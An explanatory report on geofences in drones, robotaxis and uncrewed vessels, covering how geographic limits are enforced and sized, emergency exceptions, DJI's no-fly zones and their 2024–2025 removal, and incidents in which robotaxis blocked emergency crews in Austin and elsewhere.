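# Hard-coded geographic limits in autonomous vehicles, drones and vessels, and exceptions for emergencies

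## What is a hard-coded geographic limit, and how does a machine enforce it?

A hard-coded geographic limit is a boundary in the software of a car, drone or vessel that the machine may not cross while it steers itself. Operators and regulators use these limits to keep machines away from airports, military ranges and bathing beaches, and to keep driverless taxis within permitted districts, because a machine in the wrong place can cause great harm. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues give two American examples in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. In 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C. In the 2014 and 2015 wildfire seasons, the US Forest Service reported 15 drone intrusions that complicated firefighting from the air.

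The same kind of boundary can delay a rescue. In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed patrol boat detects a person in the water 300 metres ahead, but the direct route crosses an area it may not enter because divers work there. At 5 metres per second, the direct route takes one minute and the 1,500-metre detour takes five. If nobody is diving, the detour adds four minutes and protects no one. But the boat may be unable to detect a diver below the surface, and the "person" may turn out to be a buoy.

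### Zones, constraints and exceptions

A geofence is a boundary, defined by coordinates, that a machine compares with its own position. It can enclose a keep-out zone, which the machine must not enter, or a keep-in zone, which it must not leave. *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind* (Stevens and Atkins, 2020) describes each drone zone as a polygon on the map with a minimum and a maximum altitude, which makes it a block of air with vertical sides. A zone for a boat or a car needs only the polygon.

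*Geofencing guidance for Urban Vehicle Access Regulations* (Sadler, 2021) uses "geofencing" for any virtual perimeter around a real area, including one that a computer generates on the move. European drone rules use the word more narrowly, for a function that takes over the controls to keep the drone out of an area. They call a function that only detects a possible breach and alerts the pilot "geo-awareness", a term with a legal definition (EUR-Lex, 2025).

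A keep-in zone is often part of an automated system's operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. A robotaxi's domain might cover certain districts of one city, up to a certain speed, in any weather short of heavy snow. A snowstorm would then put the car outside its domain even if it were still inside its keep-in zone.

The controller, the software that turns a plan into steering and speed, can treat a limit as a hard or a soft constraint. It may never violate a hard constraint, however much obeying it worsens other results, but it may violate a soft constraint at a penalty.

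A solid line between traffic lanes is a spatial prohibition only a few centimetres wide, and it shows the difference between a hard constraint and a ranked rule. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that ranks its rules, with "do not cross solid lane line" just above the same rule for dashed lines. When a car blocked the way, the planner crossed the dashed line if the next lane had a gap. If changing lanes would have caused a collision, it crossed the solid line and overtook on the shoulder. It could not have used the shoulder if the solid line had been a hard constraint.

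An exception is a defined case in which a machine may cross a limit. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that includes such an exception. The framework stores a base rule, "do not cross a solid line", and a layer above it that permits crossing with caution to get past a stalled vehicle.

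An override is an action by a person that suspends a limit. It may come from someone on board, a pilot with a transmitter, or a remote assistant, who responds to a vehicle's queries or approves a manoeuvre without steering. Unlike an exception, which is written in advance, an override happens on the spot and may be an offence. In Sadler's scheme for zero-emission zones, hybrid vehicles switch to battery power at the boundary. A driver can override this change, but the vehicle logs the override and the authority receives it as an infringement.

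### Position, polygon and prediction

*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a slide presentation by NASA researchers Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, lists four tasks for a geofencing system: load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations, and act. The method is not limited to drones. A patent titled *Assured Geo-Containment and Conformance Enforcement System for Air, Ground, and Marine Vehicles* covers all three kinds of vehicle with one design, which uses the vehicle's position, velocity and dynamics to calculate a minimum safe distance.

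To enforce a geographic limit, a machine must first estimate its position, usually from navigation satellites such as those of GPS. Buildings and terrain can block or reflect the signals. On commercial drones, the geofence usually runs on the autopilot's processor and shares its sensors. Dill and colleagues criticise this arrangement because if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. Their prototype, Safeguard, is a separate unit with its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter.

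The software then compares the position with the stored polygons. A common test draws a ray from the machine's position in any direction and counts the polygon edges it crosses. If the number is odd, the machine is inside the polygon; otherwise it is outside. The same polygons can produce different limits on different machines, because autopilots treat overlapping zones differently. In PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, a position passes if it lies inside at least one inclusion polygon and outside every exclusion polygon. ArduPilot is another open-source autopilot, which also runs on ground vehicles. According to its *GeoFencing* manual, a vehicle that leaves one inclusion zone is in breach even if it is still inside an overlapping one, unless the operator changes a setting.

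A machine that only compares its position with the boundary reacts too late, because it cannot stop instantly. *Dynamic Edge-Server Data Processing for Vehicle Geofencing* (Brogeby and Ebbesson, 2026) points out that a geofence which reacts only at the crossing keeps a vehicle near the area rather than in it, so the system has to predict. The paper builds on the Model Predictive Geofence, a method that does most of the calculation before the journey. A computer works backwards from the forbidden side of the boundary to find every combination of position, speed and heading from which the vehicle would end up outside. It stores one bit for each combination, marking it safe or unsafe, and on the road the vehicle only looks up its current state. A table for some 900 square kilometres, enough to cover Gothenburg and a town 50 kilometres away, takes 90 gigabytes of memory.

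### How wide the buffer must be

Simpler systems put a fixed buffer in front of the boundary. For a drone that can hover, Stevens and Atkins derive its width from the braking distance. A drone at speed *V* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops after *V*/*a* seconds, and in that time it covers *V*²/2*a* metres. To this a designer must add the distance flown during the delay *t* before braking begins, and the possible error *e* in the position:

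*d* = *Vt* + *V*²/2*a* + *e*

A drone flying at 15 metres per second, with a half-second delay before it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, travels 7.5 metres before braking and 22.5 metres while braking. It therefore needs a buffer of 30 metres, or 35 metres if its position may be wrong by 5 metres.

Doubling the speed in the example, or instead leaving the braking to a human pilot, shows what affects the result. The second change assumes a reaction time of three seconds, the minimum that the European standard for geo-awareness, EN 4709-003, sets for tests. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* page reproduces part of that standard, which dates from March 2026.

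| Case | Delay | Braking | Position error | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 5 m | 35 m |
| Automatic braking, 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 5 m | 110 m |
| Pilot brakes after a warning, 15 m/s | 45 m | 22.5 m | 5 m | 72.5 m |

Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a fast machine needs a disproportionately wide margin. The German aviation authority's method, as Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator* implements it, also allows for errors in the map and in holding position. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air and must turn back, so Stevens and Atkins base its buffer on the turning circle and the wind. By their formula, an aircraft flying at 15 metres per second and turning at 30 degrees per second needs a buffer of about 29 metres in still air and about 45 metres with a tailwind of 5 metres per second.

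The buffer lies outside the legal boundary of a keep-out zone and inside that of a keep-in zone, so either way the vehicle is barred from more space than the law requires. A square no-fly zone 200 metres on a side covers 40,000 square metres, but with a 35-metre buffer the drone must avoid nearly 72,000. If two such zones are 60 metres apart, their buffers overlap and close the lawful passage between them. Brogeby and Ebbesson show the same effect inside a keep-in zone, where a fixed margin closes a narrow neck between two larger areas, and predicting the vehicle's motion from its actual state reopens it.

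Safeguard partly does this by recalculating its buffers in flight. The inner buffer equals the greatest distance the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment, and the warning line is farther from the boundary by a factor the operator chooses. A slow drone can therefore fly closer to the boundary than a fast one.

### What happens at the edge

A machine's response to a geographic limit can range from a warning to a deliberate crash. Under the standard EN 4709-003, a drone must alert its pilot by sound, light, text or vibration, but automatic geofencing is optional. A stricter system prevents the drone from taking off inside a keep-out zone, an approach that DJI, a leading drone manufacturer, made familiar.

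An aircraft or vessel can stop at the boundary or steer away from it. ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* page describes multicopters that halt before the boundary and in some cases plan a path around it. An aeroplane running the same software can report the breach and do nothing else, or it can fly home or to a set return point. Some vehicles carry a safety filter, software that checks each command and changes those that would breach a constraint. An automated car that cannot continue safely adopts a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. The most drastic response is Safeguard's termination signal, which can cut the motors over an empty field or, near people, cut them and release a parachute.

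These responses vary widely in how much room they leave for an emergency. A warning leaves the decision with the pilot, while automatic return can take it away when the pilot most needs it. After a breach, ArduPilot ignores an aeroplane pilot's steering corrections until the aircraft is back inside the fence, because the inputs that caused the breach might also prevent the recovery. This is sensible for a beginner, but it would also ignore a pilot who had just crossed the boundary to avoid a helicopter. ArduPilot lets pilots disable every fence with a switch on the transmitter, but only if they have set it up beforehand.

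### Fixed zones and zones sent during operation

Some zones are stored in the machine's memory before it sets off, and others are sent to it on the way. *Controlling interactions with other systems* (Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, 2021) describes a simulated quarry where driverless haulers used both kinds. Fixed zones surrounded places such as the loading point, where only one hauler was allowed at a time. When a hauler's brakes failed, the system responded to the emergency by setting a new limit. It closed the area around that hauler and ordered the others in its path to drive away, including one at the loading point.

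Fixed zones still hold when the link to the server fails, but they go out of date. EN 4709-003 is based on the assumption that zone data need no update during a flight, so a drone built only to that minimum would give no warning of a zone that the authorities declared around a fire after take-off. It would also continue to treat a zone as active if the authorities lifted it during the flight.

Sending zones during operation solves that problem but makes the machine depend on the network. Brogeby and Ebbesson load their large table piece by piece from a server as the vehicle drives. If the vehicle lacks the piece for its current position, it must treat that position as unsafe and brake hard, which they acknowledge can cause an accident. Their system therefore slows the vehicle when data may arrive late.

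### How a coded prohibition becomes stricter than the law

Legal prohibitions usually have exceptions. On British roads, a driver must not cross a double white line whose nearer line is continuous, but the government's guidance, *Road markings* (2023), lists several lawful reasons to cross: to turn into a side road or property, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cycle, horse or road works vehicle moving at no more than 10 miles per hour. For certain other continuous lines, the guidance has a general exception, "except in an emergency".

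Much of this can be lost when the rules are put into a map. sakurapuare's *Drawing Lanes* documents an editor for the maps of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. It has a column for whether a lane change is allowed, and the entry for every type of solid line is "No". A planner that used only this column would apply a stricter rule than the one human drivers follow on the same road.

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, describe a small automated vehicle, the CyCab, that comes up behind a lorry unloading furniture, with a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. The CyCab stays there until the lorry leaves. A human driver would wait a while, check the opposite lane and go round, and Morignot and Nashashibi think nobody would blame the driver. They accept that this breaks the letter of the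 French rules, so their example concerns custom as much as law.

American drone law contains a much broader exception. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* allows a remote pilot to deviate from any rule in Part 107 "to the extent necessary" to meet an emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot must report the deviation if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. The FAA had first proposed to leave out this exception because a small drone can simply land, according to its reasoning as reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency*. It changed its mind after commenters described cases in which landing is dangerous, such as when a crewed aircraft approaches from below, and it accepted that a pilot might have to enter controlled airspace to avoid a collision. The exception does not cover situations that the pilot foresaw before take-off, and the pilot must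 sacrifice the drone if it endangers human life.

A polygon marks a boundary but doesn't include the legal exceptions to it. If a programmer codes the airspace boundary as a hard constraint with no exceptions, the drone will stop where the law would have let its pilot continue, and the buffer will make it stop short of the legal line. There are good reasons to code it this way. Dill and colleagues deliberately kept Safeguard very simple because a simple system is cheaper to certify and can then restrain a complicated autopilot that would be too expensive to certify. Each exception also adds conditions that someone has to define and test.

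### Three causes of failure

A machine may obey a limit when an emergency required crossing it (a missed exception) or cross a limit when no emergency required it (an unjustified exception). Either error may have any of three causes, which call for different repairs.

The limit itself can delay a rescue. A patrol boat may have the correct map and position, and its software may correctly identify a person in the water, but the boat still takes the longer route because its instructions contain no exception for rescue. Better sensors would not change this. Someone has to rewrite the rule or decide that it should stand.

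Another is a wrong map or position. The boat may carry an old chart showing a divers' area that ended last month, or a satellite error may place the boat inside a zone it has not reached. The UK Civil Aviation Authority reported in a safety notice, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* (2023), that the airspace maps built into some manufacturers' drones differed from the official ones, and that this had contributed to incidents in which pilots flew in restricted airspace without knowing it. Position errors can be hard to fix. Sadler reports signal trouble among London's tall buildings, where the suggested remedy was to move the boundary outwards to where the buildings are lower. This makes the system more reliable but the limit even wider.

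The remaining cause is a failure to perceive the emergency. The boat has a rescue exception and an accurate chart, but it mistakes the swimmer's head for a float in its camera image, so the exception is never triggered. If it instead mistakes a float for a head, it crosses the divers' area unnecessarily. An investigator can separate the causes by asking what the boat would have done if its chart had been correct, it had known its exact position and it had identified the swimmer with certainty. If it would still have gone around the divers' area, the fault lies in the limit.

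## What happened when drones refused to fly in no-fly zones?

From 2013 to 2025, DJI built no-fly zones into its drones, though no American rule required it to. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* cites an estimate that DJI has 90% of the world's consumer market, so the company's map determined where most hobbyists, and many police and fire crews, could take off. DJI then replaced the blocks with warnings, partly because, it said, the blocks delayed rescuers. The system sometimes failed to grant exceptions that were justified and sometimes granted ones that were not, though much of the testimony comes from companies with something to sell.

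### Airports, the White House and wildfires

DJI's first no-fly zones surrounded airports. In January 2015 one of its drones crashed in the White House compound. Two days later Kedmey (2015) reported that the company would add a zone with a 15.5-mile radius around central Washington, and others around more than 10,000 airports. According to AVweb's *Drones Programmed to Avoid Airports and the White House*, a drone inside the Washington zone would not take off, and one that strayed in would land.

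A block like this also stops people who have permission. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) gives the example of an airline that wants to inspect its own aircraft by drone. In November 2015 DJI announced a redesigned system, called GEO, that let users with a verified account unlock some zones themselves. A phone number and a credit card were enough to register. GEO also added temporary zones, for instance above a forest fire.

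By 2017 GEO had four types of zone, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a collision that year between a drone and an Army helicopter. Warning zones and enhanced warning zones alerted the pilot. In an authorisation zone the drone would not fly until the pilot unlocked it, and in a restricted zone the pilot had to apply to DJI. A drone that reached the edge of a restricted zone slowed down and hovered, according to DJI instructions quoted by Hunterbrook. If it got inside, it landed automatically, and the pilot could only steer it sideways on the way down.

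Wildfires were harder to map than airports because they start without notice. The FAA puts temporary flight restrictions over most large fires, but the Interior Department's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* (2016) explains that crews control 98% of wildfires within 24 hours, before anyone requests a restriction. The department therefore began sending the locations of new fires directly to mapping companies, which passed them on to GEO, DJI's geofencing system. Pilots still had to connect to the internet for their drones to receive the data.

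### Two approvals for one flight

A pilot could unlock an authorisation zone up to three days ahead on DJI's website, or on the spot with an internet connection. Restricted zones took longer, because a DJI employee had to read each application.

Pilots with the regulator's permission to fly still needed DJI to unlock their drones. Near many American airports, a pilot can get immediate clearance through LAANC, the FAA's automated approval system. By DJI's own account, the pilot then had to apply to the company and wait for a manual review. In *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, Hollister's February 2025 interview for The Verge, DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, described what this meant for a roof inspector. About half of the urban area in the United States lies in controlled airspace, and an inspector working there might receive FAA clearance for a fixed period that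 ran out before DJI responded.

Welsh told Hollister that DJI tried to process applications within an hour. DroneDJ had earlier reported that a round-the-clock team promised professional operators an answer within 30 minutes. Both figures are targets, so they don't show how long the slowest applicants waited.

Police and fire services could ask for a standing unlock instead. A Colorado state web page, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, offers a template letter for agencies to ask DJI to exempt all their drones from geofencing throughout the state. DJI also ran a "qualified entities" programme for such agencies. According to Wayne Baker, DJI's director of public safety integration, pilots still had trouble when they changed logins or worked in another area. The programme was therefore least reliable in disasters, when crews often go to help neighbouring agencies.

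The FAA can issue an emergency approval to fly in parts of controlled airspace where its automatic system approves no flights, but DJI still required documents before unlocking a drone there. When a member of the public asked how to resolve this conflict, the FAA replied that it "does not dictate service terms for DJI".

### Did the lock delay any rescues?

DJI's evidence of delays is mostly anecdotal. Baker recalled a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to go through permissions, but gave no date, place or length of delay. Welsh spoke of first responders who lost "precious minutes or hours". When Hollister asked whether anyone had died or been injured because DJI had unlocked a drone too late, Baker said the company had no such case on record, though one could "reasonably infer" that a delay had reduced a victim's chances.

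DJI also keeps a map of people reportedly saved with the help of drones, with more than 1,000 entries since 2013. The map is good evidence that drones save lives. But the lock was in force for most of that period, so it is also evidence that many rescuers flew despite the lock or in places where it did not apply.

The fire at Notre-Dame in Paris on 15 April 2019 is, at most, a case where DJI granted an exception in time. Firefighters used two DJI drones with cameras to assess the blaze and position their hoses, according to Aviation Today's *Notre-Dame Cathedral Fire Fought with Drones* (2019). DJI confirmed to The Verge that it had lifted its Paris restrictions for the operation, and neither account mentions a delay. But Coptrz, a drone dealer, suspected that the official drones had no active lock, and a contributor to a forum thread, *DJI Drones used to monitor Notre Dame Cathedral fire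 in Paris*, claimed that DJI's map did not include the Paris flight ban.

In the best-documented case, a software fault in August 2017 stopped DJI's self-unlock feature from working for some users in certain temporary no-fly zones, so people with permission could not fly there. After many complaints, DJI switched off all temporary zones without telling its customers until it had repaired the fault, so that authorised users could carry on with firefighting, disaster recovery and air shows. DJI restored the zones in October.

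On 21 September, while the app's zones for temporary restrictions were off, a hobbyist in Brooklyn flew his drone 2.5 miles out over the water and hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter. Two temporary restrictions covered the area, one of them for the United Nations General Assembly. The hobbyist knew of neither and told investigators that he relied on the app to tell him whether he could fly. The NTSB noted that his tablet had no mobile data connection and would probably not have received the zones even if they had been on. It attributed the collision to his flying the drone beyond his line of sight.

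### When the exception caused the trouble

In August 2018, a hobbyist waiting for a balloon ride in Driggs, Idaho, wanted to film the other balloons with his drone. The field was in an authorisation zone because of a nearby airport, so he acknowledged the warnings, unlocked the zone himself and flew the drone into a balloon with three people on board. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the collision lists the probable cause as the pilot's decision to fly close to another aircraft without the skill or coordination to do so. The exception was unjustified because he had no emergency and had not notified the airport, but the unlocking step did not check either condition.

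The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A21O0069* describes a different risk, which comes from standing unlocks for public agencies. In August 2021, police near Toronto were looking for a potentially armed person close to Buttonville airport. Their drone, hovering at 400 feet under the approach path, collided with a Cessna that was about to land. The student and instructor on board were unhurt and landed safely.

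DJI's software would normally have prompted the police pilot to confirm that he had authorisation for the flight. No prompt appeared because DJI had unlocked the force's drones at the force's request. The pilot knew he needed permission from air traffic services but went ahead without it because the matter was urgent. A prompt might therefore have made no difference, and the Board did not list its absence among the causes. The Board blamed an overloaded pilot and an untrained observer who was watching the video screen instead of the sky.

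In Canada, the slow step was official approval. The air navigation service took nine hours on average to answer requests in 2022, and its application had no way to give police priority at the time of the collision. When investigators later requested a flight at the same spot and height, controllers refused and told them to reapply for 100 feet. Removing the manufacturer's lock had saved the police time, but it also removed the last automatic reminder that other aircraft might be using the same airspace.

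### Why DJI gave up the block

DJI began to remove its restricted zones in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. DJI (2025) announced the change for the United States for 13 January 2025. Former restricted zones would appear as enhanced warning zones based on FAA data, and the pilot could dismiss the warning and fly on. heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* gives the same timetable.

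The company mainly argued that the operator is responsible for a flight. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, which does not stop its pilot from entering closed airspace, and noted that no regulator had required geofencing in more than ten years. Hollister suggested that regulators might have seen no need because the largest manufacturer already geofenced its drones. Some evidence supports this. In 2015 Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America. When the bill stalled, Leswing remarked that it might not matter, because the industry seemed ready to solve the problem itself.

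DJI also said that its zones did not match the law. It had based its airport zones on an international standard, and they differed in places from the FAA's maps, which confused pilots. This is a good reason to replace the map, as DJI did, but a weaker reason to stop enforcing a correct one.

The delays to emergency crews and the double approval are stronger objections to the flight blocks, because a better map would not have fixed them. A different unlocking process might have. DJI could in principle have let an FAA clearance open the zone automatically, leaving one approval instead of two. The company has not discussed this option in its public explanations. Welsh said it had considered keeping blocks around a few very sensitive places but decided against it, because even those would take responsibility away from the operator.

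DJI had its own interests in the decision. Reviewing applications required staff day and night, and Welsh said the burden had been "growing exponentially", though he denied that cost was the motive. Customers disliked the lock, and he thought drivers would switch brands if a car behaved the same way. DJI was also facing a possible ban on new products in the United States, but insisted that the change had nothing to do with politics. It now describes GEO as having always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with a drone that will not start its motors.

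### What the critics feared

Brendan Schulman, who previously ran DJI's policy department, was one of the sharpest critics. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). He was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace rules.

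Some independent support comes from a 2018 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that compared recorded drone flights with DJI's zones. AVweb reported that the researchers found the zones "relatively ineffective" unless they imposed operational restrictions. Zones that only warned pilots, or that pilots could easily override, deterred few flights. DJI has since switched to such zones throughout the United States.

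A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that the team had dozens of times detected a DJI drone switching on and off inside protected airspace while its owner tried to work out why it would not start. The delay gave police time to find the owner and explain the rules before the drone took off, a benefit that would not appear in flight statistics. The writer expected more incidents once the lock was removed.

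DJI's answer to such fears was Remote ID, a radio signal that gives a drone's identifying number and the positions of the drone and its operator. The company compares it to a licence plate. The United States began enforcing its use in early 2024. Remote ID does not stop anybody from taking off, so it cannot delay a rescue crew. It lets the police trace an offender, but only once the drone is in the air, when firefighting aircraft may already have had to leave a wildfire.

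Remote ID also exempts drones under 250 grams flown for recreation, although DJI's old zones applied to them. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, an FAA-funded project, used Remote ID receivers to study drone traffic near airports, but the signals' limited range restricted its data. According to *Flying* magazine, the study found many flights above the legal height or without authorisation, and listed low adoption of Remote ID and the removal of geofencing among the factors that make matters worse.

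### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, Peter Akemann launched a small DJI drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, an amphibious water-dropping plane that was fighting the fire, and left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. The two crew members landed safely.

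The plane stayed on the ground for four days. A judge sentenced Akemann to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

The American zones were still in place at the time of this collision, so their removal cannot have caused it. The collision also does not prove that a hard block fails, because DJI had not placed one over the fire. Welsh said the company had put up a self-unlocking zone there as an intermediate measure. Akemann's lawyers told Courthouse News that he had relied on the geofencing and that it had failed. Public accounts do not establish whether the zone data reached his drone, whether he unlocked the zone, or whether the software malfunctioned. Even the strictest rule would have made no difference if the data never arrived, but if he unlocked the zone, the exception was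 too easy to obtain.

The collision weakens one of DJI's arguments. Welsh correctly said that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", but Akemann was careless rather than malicious. His lawyer said he wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down. A working block might well have stopped someone like him at the edge of the zone.

Welsh argued that a hard lock could also hamper the firefighters' own drones, while sightseers who had not downloaded the restriction flew freely. Firefighters increasingly depend on drones. Avitt (2026) reports in *Busy airspace*, an article for the US Forest Service, that the agency's drone flights at active incidents rose by 2,483% between 2019 and 2025. Standing unlocks for registered agencies could have reduced the interference with firefighters' drones, but DJI's experience with crews working away from home suggests that they would not have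 eliminated it.

Remote ID was not an easy solution either. The drone weighed less than 250 grams, and DJI told Hollister it did not know whether the drone had been broadcasting. The company gave the FBI the buyer's email address and shipping details.

### Did unlawful flights increase?

Recorded drone incursions near American wildfires rose sharply in 2025 and stayed high in 2026. The earlier total in Avitt's article covers 2018 to 2024 (DroneXL, 2026), and the 2026 figure comes from a later DroneXL report (2026).

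| Period | Recorded incursions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 125, or about 18 a year | Avitt; DroneXL |
| 2025, Eaton and Palisades fires | 184 | Avitt |
| 2025, all other wildfires | 34 | Avitt (by subtraction) |
| 2026, to late August | 67 | DroneXL |

Without the two Los Angeles fires, 2025 had nearly twice the earlier yearly average. The gap shrinks if the baseline is the seasonal average of 23 that DroneXL (2024) took from interagency data. The Los Angeles figure is weak evidence about the effect of DJI's decision, because those fires began before the change, burned next to a huge city and attracted a special team with detection equipment. That team recorded 49 detections and interceptions in one day. American pilots also had to accept the update in the app before the old zones disappeared.

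The 2026 count comes from a very bad fire season. By late August, fires had burned about 2.4 million acres in Oregon alone, and more fires give sightseers more places to fly. A few incidents can also make up much of the total. The sheriff of Spokane County, Washington, reported 26 incursions on 2 August, more than a third of the national figure if it includes them. Magill (2026) reports five more at one fire in Oregon, where crews had to ground their aircraft.

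Agencies also count incursions differently. The Interior Department (2026) recorded only 53 in 2025, of which 44 interfered with firefighting aircraft or threatened to. The Forest Service suspects its own figure is too low, because observers miss drones when visibility is poor or when they don't have the right equipment.

Even a perfect count of drones over wildfires would be a poor test of the old restricted zones, because DJI's fire zones were temporary and many pilots could unlock them or never received them. The hard blocks were around airports, prisons and power stations, where the figures are even weaker. Drone Industry Review (2025), a trade site, claims that incursions rose 26% in 2025 and that the FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month. Those reports are of sightings, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has described how hard it is to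 identify a drone in flight.

DJI changed its software in Europe on three different dates, which should make Europe a better comparison. The company says the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk", but its statement gives no figures. TheFutureParty's *DJI Ends "Restricted Zone" Geofencing*, a newsletter item, claims that DJI had to keep its blocks around EU airports. If so, the European experience cannot show what happens when airport blocks are removed.

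Detection companies may already have the data for a fairer test. Only DJI changed its drones, so a jump in its share of violations after January 2025 would suggest that the removal was responsible. Dedrone's *Drone Violations Database* attributes 88% of the violations it has detected in North America to DJI, but that single figure covers the whole period since January 2023. Better numbers may come from an FAA study of drone incursions at wildfires, which would be required by a bill that the House of Representatives passed in March 2026. The bill was waiting in the Senate in late August.

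## Why do robotaxis get stuck or get in the way at emergencies?

DJI's locks kept some drones away from emergencies, whereas robotaxis have mostly caused problems by driving into emergency scenes or stopping in front of crews trying to reach them. Most of the American incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and one involved Amazon's Zoox. Usually the software misread the scene, or the car stopped in the way because the software could not determine how to proceed. Over-strict geofences were rarely the cause.

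### Why the car stops when it is unsure

Where a confused human driver would slow down, look around and improvise, an automated car adopts a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE International's standard J3016. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence. The software estimates the reliability of its object detection, its forecast of where those objects will go and its planned path. If it determines that the car cannot drive safely within its operational design domain, the car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights.

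Stopping makes sense when the danger comes from the car itself, because a car with a failing sensor is less likely to hit anyone if it stands still. But this works only if everyone else can get past. In a narrow street or on a motorway ramp, stopping protects the car's passengers but can delay help for a patient several streets away, whom the car's sensors cannot detect.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how to get a car moving again after such a stop, compares the risk at each stopping place with an accepted threshold. On a hard shoulder, the risk is slightly above the threshold, so a remote operator can leave the car there for a while. In worse places, the operator may have to choose between leaving the car and moving it when neither is acceptable. The paper proposes shrinking the operational design domain until the car drives only where it could also stop acceptably. This would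 add another geographic limit, since a robotaxi might have to avoid a single-lane tunnel even if it could drive through it without trouble.

A robotaxi stopped in a bad place may be in a minimal risk condition, or it may be giving way, waiting at a light or blocked in by other cars.

### The Austin shooting

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, according to The Austin Chronicle, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to pick up a rider nearby (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

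According to Waymo's explanation in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the car detected a blocked road, began a U-turn, and "briefly yielded" when another ambulance appeared partway through the turn. If this is right, the software noticed the ambulance and followed the sensible rule of stopping for emergency vehicles, but it did so while the car was turning in the road. Most human drivers would have finished the turn before stopping.

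A Waymo robotaxi blocked the road for more than a minute and an ambulance turned around, according to Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*. A police officer got in and drove the car into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Emergency officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the incident had no significant effect on patient care. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transport safety group, pointed out that an officer could not have moved the car four years earlier.

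A second blockage that night lasted longer. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances were backing up behind them. Police and firefighters waved at the cars for several minutes to get them to drive on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

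A police lieutenant, William White, later told city council committees that driverless cars obey traffic signals more reliably than they obey officers. That probably helps explain why the cars stayed at Sixth and Guadalupe, but the light must have turned green several times, so a red light alone cannot have held them there. They may also have been waiting because of the people and flashing lights around them.

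The city had expected a geofence to prevent this. Staff told the committees that companies are supposed to draw a keep-out zone of roughly 1,000 feet around a major emergency. On 1 March the zone came late, and the emergency medical commander, Roger Patterson, called it "significantly smaller" than expected. Halving a zone's radius cuts its area to a quarter. A prompt, full-sized zone might have kept the first car from heading for its pick-up point, though Waymo would have had only eight minutes from the first call to set it up.

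### Hoses, smoke and a gas explosion

In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin and backed over a hose. When the hose filled with pressurised water, the car could not get off it. A fire battalion chief told the committees that this both hampered and endangered firefighters.

In Dallas, a deputy constable had to move an empty Waymo that was blocking crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) includes body camera video of the incident, but the video cannot show why the car stopped, so the cause remains unclear.

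The Zoox case is clearer because the company had to explain it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. On 20 June 2026, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. An unoccupied Zoox drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed, and firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox attributes the incident to software that might not detect heavy smoke. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

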